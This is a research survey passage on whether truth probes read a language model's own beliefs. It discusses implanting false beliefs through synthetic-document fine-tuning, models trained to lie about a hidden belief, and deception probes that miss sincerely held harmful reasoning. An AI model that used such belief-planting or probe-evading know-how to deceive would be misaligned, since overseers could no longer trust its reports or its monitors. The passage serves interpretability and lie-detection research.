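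## World truth and the model's own assessment

If a model takes Sydney to be the capital of Australia, a probe that gives "Sydney is the capital of Australia" a high score is wrong about the world but may be right about the model's own assessment. The crossed tests described so far can't distinguish a probe that tracks world truth from one that tracks the model's assessment, because their designers first drop the facts the model gets wrong. World truth and the model's assessment therefore agree on every remaining item.

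Let $M$ be +1 if the model takes a statement to be true and −1 if it takes it to be false, and let $d$ be the probe's weight on it:

$$s = aW + dM + \varepsilon.$$

As with the earlier cues, the ranking depends only on $a+d$ where the two properties agree and on $a-d$ where they disagree. They disagree in the last three rows of this table:

| Statement | Model | World truth, $W$ | Model's assessment, $M$ |
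|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra is the capital of Australia | knows the capital | +1 | +1 |
| Sydney is the capital of Australia | knows the capital | −1 | −1 |
| Sydney is the capital of Australia | always answers "Sydney" | −1 | +1 |
| Cakes bake at 450°F | trained to accept this | −1 | +1 |
| Cakes bake at 350°F | trained to accept 450°F | +1 | −1 |

### Errors the model makes on its own

A researcher can collect a model's sincere errors by establishing its default beliefs and keeping the wrong ones, but these errors are unlikely to be random. A model that names Sydney as Australia's capital has probably read many texts in which Sydney sounds like a capital, so the false sentence is also the more plausible and more probable one. A model's statements can also differ from the knowledge in its weights, for example when it repeats a common misconception, as Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023)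 point out in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*.

A probe can also be right where the model is wrong, because activations may hold evidence that the model doesn't use. Suppose a model answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia, but its activations for "Canberra" encode that the parliament sits there. A probe fitted on many sentences about capitals could learn to give weight to whether a city has a parliament, and would then correctly label Canberra as the capital.

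A probe can have high accuracy on world labels without reading the model's assessment. If the model is right about 90% of the test statements, a probe that reads its assessment perfectly is 90% accurate. A probe that is 95% accurate must disagree with the model on at least 5% of the statements.

### Implanting a false belief

A designer can also create the error by training, which changes what the model takes to be true while keeping the sentence and its world truth fixed, much as a second story changes truth in context. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this with synthetic document fine-tuning in *Believe It or Not*. They wrote a detailed description of a world in which a false claim holds, and had a language model write documents set in that world, such as textbooks and news articles. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B on one false claim at a time, using 40,000 of these documents and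 40,000 ordinary web pages.

The 24 claims fell into four groups by how hard they were to accept:

- events after the model's training data ends, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025;
- false versions of earlier events, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV tour in 2022;
- subtle technical falsehoods, such as Roman concrete healing itself by absorbing methane;
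- egregious falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

For comparison, Slocum and colleagues put the same claims in a system prompt, using the most effective of 20 persuasive versions. They also tried editing associations directly in the model's weights, which mostly failed.

Prompted and trained models both used the claims in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, though they used the egregious claims less. Prompted models often gave up a claim when another model argued against it over four turns, or when their instructions included a warning that they had learned something false. Trained models usually kept their claims when challenged in these ways, except for some of the egregious ones.

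#### What the truth probes showed

Slocum and colleagues fitted logistic regression probes at layer 35 of each edited model, using 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions. They then applied the probes to the false and real answers to questions about the implanted claim, and counted a success only if the probe classed the false answer as true and the real answer as false. The success rate was high for both prompted and trained models in most subject areas, but not for the most egregious claims. A probe fitted only on labels of real-world truth can therefore still misclassify answers about a claim implanted in the model.

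Before training, the real answer outscores the false one by $2(a+d)$ on average, and after training by $2(a-d)$, so the two gaps sum to $4a$ and differ by $4d$. If the gap went from 3 to −2, $a$ would be 0.25 and $d$ would be 1.25. Slocum and colleagues report reversals but not the sizes of the gaps. A reversed pair has a negative gap, so $d$ must exceed $a$ on average for claims that reverse consistently.

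However, $d$ here reflects everything the training changed. After 40,000 documents about baking at 450°F, the false sentence is also more probable and more familiar. One could control for this by training another copy of the model on documents that repeat the claim equally often to refute it. Events after the training data ends are a particularly weak test because Slocum and colleagues chose surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime, so the false versions in which they never happened were already plausible to the original model.

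#### Prompted claims and trained claims

The result for prompted models is harder to explain if the probe tracks the model's own assessment. These models readily gave up the claim, yet the probe classified it as true, as it did for the trained models. The probe may have been tracking what the prompt asserted.

The falsity-word count that Sutradhar and Roger used on Qwen3-8B did separate the two cases. The ordinary model had a high count for prompted false claims. Models trained on documents about one false claim had a low count for that claim but a high count for other false claims. The two studies used different models and texts, but the contrast suggests that a truth probe can classify a sentence as true while other activity in the model still indicates that it is false.

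Crossing training with prompting would test this directly. One copy of a model learns from documents that cakes bake at 450°F, and another copy does not. Each copy is then tested with prompts asserting 450°F and with prompts asserting 350°F. The output of a probe for truth in context should depend on the prompt, while the output of a probe for the model's own assessment should depend on the training. The prompts should state the temperature without arguing for it, because a persuasive prompt might also change the model's assessment.

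#### Can any probe still find the falsehood?

A standard probe might miss a difference that another direction would reveal. To look for such a direction, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and included 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained linear probes at layer 15 to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested them on the remaining one. The implanted true facts stop the probe from succeeding just by detecting that a fact came from synthetic documents.

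The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but they missed all of those about events after the training data ends and three of the five about earlier events. So a trained model can represent a plausible falsehood in a way that these probes can't distinguish from genuine knowledge, though the probes can detect less plausible falsehoods.

Slocum and colleagues warn that a detectable trace of a claim doesn't necessarily mean the model disbelieves it. When they broke one probe's direction into simpler components, some responded to hypothetical scenarios and others to how normal a text seemed. The synthetic documents also contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages. The probe could be detecting a record of how strange the claim sounded in training.

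Some implanted claims have no single correct label for $M$. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The training can also damage the model more widely. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things were real or fictional, and found that a model trained on documents about a single false claim lost much of its ability to tell the two apart. A study of implanted beliefs should therefore label a claim as accepted only if several behavioural tests agree, and check that the probe still works on facts the training did not cover.

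### Lies and sincerely held falsehoods

A lie is a false statement that the speaker believes is false. A detector that looks for a conflict between what a model writes and what it takes to be true should therefore find nothing when the model sincerely holds the false view. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) makes this claim about harmful behaviour and compares two small models that give the same hostile reply to one kind of question. One replies without justification, and the other first reasons that hostility protects the user. Just before the answer, a probe fitted to detect deception flagged the first model every time and never flagged the second.

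A control weakens the interpretation that the second model believed its own reasoning. When the model processed a human-written justification with the same content, the probe flagged it every time. A sincerely held view should not depend on who wrote the words, so the probe may have been responding to particular wording.

Haralambiev also proves that no efficient probe can beat guessing if the cases that trigger the harmful behaviour are as hard to predict as the output of a pseudorandom function, which no efficient test can tell from random output. A rule about one topic is much simpler, and it is an open question whether real models ever reach such complexity. The experiment used models with 4 to 7 billion parameters and did not test truth probes on factual statements.

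A truth probe that reads the model's own assessment should give a high score to a false statement the model believes. That is the right result for a lie detector, but it means the probe can't be relied on to catch false statements.

#### Checking that a model holds the belief it denies

To test a lie detector, a researcher needs models that believe the opposite of what they write. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of open models that earlier researchers had trained to deceive, and found limited evidence that most of them held such beliefs. A model trained to give a false answer might now believe it, or might produce it automatically without representing it as false.

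For their own 13 models, they kept only responses where the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief. One kind of model acts as though the user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. The conversation doesn't reveal the user's gender, so whether the denial is a lie depends on what the model believes.

Training on written reasoning could teach a model to write about a belief that does not guide its answers, so Cooney and colleagues also used new tasks that need the belief only indirectly. For example, translating "I went to the bakery" into French requires choosing between masculine and feminine forms. Models with a hidden belief about gender acted on it in 60% of such cases when built on Qwen 3.5 27B and 78% when built on Qwen 3.6 27B.

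The drop in accuracy from prompted to trained lies, mentioned earlier, differed between detectors. The table gives medians:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe fitted after honest and deceptive instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using the probabilities of yes/no answers | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

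Both probes still tended to rank lies above honest answers, with an AUROC of 0.75. So part of the fall in accuracy comes from the cut-off, which Cooney and colleagues had set so that 1% of ordinary responses would count as lies.

A control experiment used a system prompt instead of training to produce the gender behaviour. The "Did you lie?" probe kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so training probably caused its drop in accuracy. The other two detectors were near chance even with the prompt, so they may fail on this kind of lie.

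A language model that read the written reasoning as well as the answer scored 0.82 on the trained models, but it had an advantage because the selection kept only lies with visible evidence in the reasoning. Cooney and colleagues call this circular. Showing that a model holds a belief it denies is a form of lie detection, so the test set contains only lies that some method can already detect. The same problem affects any attempt to label $M$, so a probe validated on beliefs that show up in behaviour may still fail on other beliefs.

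### From passing the tests to reading a belief

Suppose a probe ranks statements by world truth on every crossed dataset anyone has built. To conclude that it reads what the model takes to be true, we need at least five premises:

1. The probe does not depend appreciably on any of the cues that the datasets reversed.
2. It does not depend on a cue that nobody tested.
3. The model's assessment matched world truth on the test items, including while the model processed the story or instruction.
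4. The probe gets its answers from that assessment, and not from other evidence in the activations.
5. The assessment is the model's own, and not that of a character it is simulating.

Passing the tests supports the premise about the tested cues, but truth can outweigh each cue separately without outweighing several together, as happened with the "Did you lie?" probe on Gemma 4. Checking the model's answers without context supports the match between its assessment and world truth only in that setting. After a long conversation about chakras, for example, its assessment may differ from its default belief. Implanted falsehoods test whether the probe follows the model's assessment or other evidence. Slocum and colleagues' reversals suggest that it follows the assessment, subject to the reservations above about likelihood and prompting.

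#### Any property can look like knowledge

Farquhar and colleagues show why untested cues are hard to rule out. They study the label-free method Contrast-Consistent Search, which requires a probe's answers to be consistent. For each question, let $p^+$ be the probability that the probe gives the answer "yes" and $p^-$ the probability it gives "no". The method minimises

$$\big[p^+ - (1-p^-)\big]^2 + \min\{p^+, p^-\}^2.$$

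The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is zero when the probe is certain of one answer. Let $h$ be 1 or 0 according to any yes/no property of the questions, such as whether a question has an even number of letters. A probe with $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1-h$ makes both terms zero, so it meets the requirement perfectly while ignoring the answer.

This proof doesn't cover probes trained on labels, because the labels rule out most such properties. But aliased properties remain, and there is no complete list of them to test.

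#### Whose knowledge is it?

Farquhar and colleagues also tested which property these methods find. They gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice. Methods that use no labels found Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In another experiment, the prompt described Alice's general attitude towards companies without stating her answer to each question. On texts about companies, nearly half of the Contrast-Consistent Search probes learned her opinion, although the probes differed only in their random starting weights.

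"Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery" conjectures that future methods that use no labels will also struggle to distinguish a model's knowledge from a simulated character's. A labelled crossed dataset can rule out that a probe is tracking Alice's opinions, because they are sometimes wrong. It can't rule out that the probe is tracking the opinions of a character who is right about every test item, such as a well-informed author. Experiments with quirky models show that a probe can recover the facts when the prompt asks for Bob's opinion, but those facts could still be the view of a simulated expert.

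Only items on which a model and a simulated expert disagree can distinguish the two. Slocum and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B to accept that cakes bake at 450°F. In its reasoning, the model noted that 350°F was common advice but still decided on 450°F. A probe for the common view should therefore favour 350°F, while a probe for the model's own assessment should favour 450°F. This contrast requires that the implanted claim leave the common view intact. Training documents that describe a world in which every baker uses 450°F would change both the common view and the model's assessment.

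#### Four conditions for a belief

These premises matter only if language models have beliefs. One sceptical argument is that a model can't be tracking truth because it is trained only to predict text. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses a system's goal with how it achieves the goal. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, and they came to track the truth in some domains because it was useful. A model might likewise track truth because this helps it predict text, though the paper leaves open whether any model does.

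Herrmann and Levinstein also explain why the usual ways of measuring belief don't carry over to models. To find out which of two claims a person thinks is more likely, we can let them choose between winning a dollar if the first is true and winning a dollar if the second is. A model can't receive the dollar, and there is no reason to think it would want it. But researchers can inspect and edit a model's activations, so Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking for beliefs there.

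"Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs" sets four conditions for a belief-like representation, which can be met to varying degrees: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Crossed datasets mainly test the first three. Opposed items test accuracy when a misleading cue is present, negated sentences test one form of coherence, and transfer to new subjects tests uniformity. But accuracy counts in favour of belief only on facts the model can be expected to know, because a probe that is accurate about the world even where the model is wrong would be a poor guide to the model's beliefs.

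A model uses the distinction between true and false only if that distinction affects what it writes. Even a perfect score on a crossed dataset cannot show this, because scoring a sentence does not involve changing anything inside the model.

### Does training on all four cells build in the answer?

On its training data, a probe trained on all four cells separates world truth from truth in context only because its labels force it to. Each activation in Llama 3.3 70B has 8,192 numbers, so a linear probe with a constant term can fit any labelling of up to 8,193 activations, barring special coincidences. A perfect fit to 1,600 prompts would therefore show nothing, since the probe could fit them just as well with random labels.

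A probe that succeeds on new contexts and cues has learned more than arbitrary labels, because training on random labels would give it no advantage on stories and subjects it had never seen. The strongest evidence comes from a cue absent from the training set. For example, von Klinski and colleagues trained a probe on forced-opposite questions, and it ranked answers correctly after persona prompts. For the probe to do this, the activations must already have separated the statements along some direction.

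Even if a probe finds a world-truth direction, the model may not use it. In the earlier example, each activation has two numbers, one for world truth (1 or −1) and one for truth in context (1.5 or −1.5). Suppose the later layers add the two numbers and the model answers "true" if the sum is positive. After the Paris story, "Paris is the capital of Italy" gives −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, so the model answers "true". A probe trained on all four cells uses only the first number and gets world truth right after every new story. But changing that number from −1 to 1 never changes the model's answer, because the second number is always larger in absolute value.

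Editing activations can show whether a direction has an effect, but Marks and Tegmark measured only how their edits changed the model's verdict. This is a narrow test, because a direction might control only the model's use of the word "true".

Slocum and colleagues' behavioural tests would better show whether the probe's direction acts as a belief. An experimenter could take a model that has not learned the false baking temperature, move its activations for "Cakes bake at 450°F" towards "true" along that direction, and ask for the smart-oven code. If the code sets the oven to 450°F and the model defends that choice when challenged, the direction plays part of the role of a belief. If the model calls the sentence true but still writes code for 350°F, the direction affects the model's verdict on the sentence but not how it uses the fact.
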